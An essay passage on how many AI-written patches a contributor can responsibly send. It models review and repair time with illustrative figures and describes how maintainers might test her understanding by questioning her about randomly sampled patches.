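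Suppose the person who must answer for AI-written patches sends 300 of them in a nine-week cycle, or between six and seven per working day. She would have a little over an hour for each, which is enough to understand a three-line fix in a driver she knows but far too little for most changes to memory locking. Suppose also that 5% of her patches eventually need repair and each repair takes her a day. At a steady pace, repairs would take 15 days of every cycle, a third of her working time, leaving less than an hour for each new patch. The repair figures are invented, but they show why the duty to fix one's own mistakes limits how much a careful person can send, even when writing the patches takes no time.

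Agents could also take over much of the repair work that used to slow her down, and she might then send 600. An agent can also repair a bug when the signer has left, so maintainers may come to depend less on the original author. That would be a real gain for old drivers that nobody looks after. But somebody still has to decide whether the repair is right, and if whoever wrote the first patch never knew what it was for, an agent can't work that out from the code alone.

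A maintainer can test whether a contributor understands the 300 patches she sent by asking her about ten chosen at random. If she cannot explain a fifth of the 300, the ten would include at least one of those about 89% of the time. She could have an LLM answer written questions, but on a video call or at a conference she would have to explain the patches herself. A maintainer could reasonably put the other 290 on hold until she had done so.
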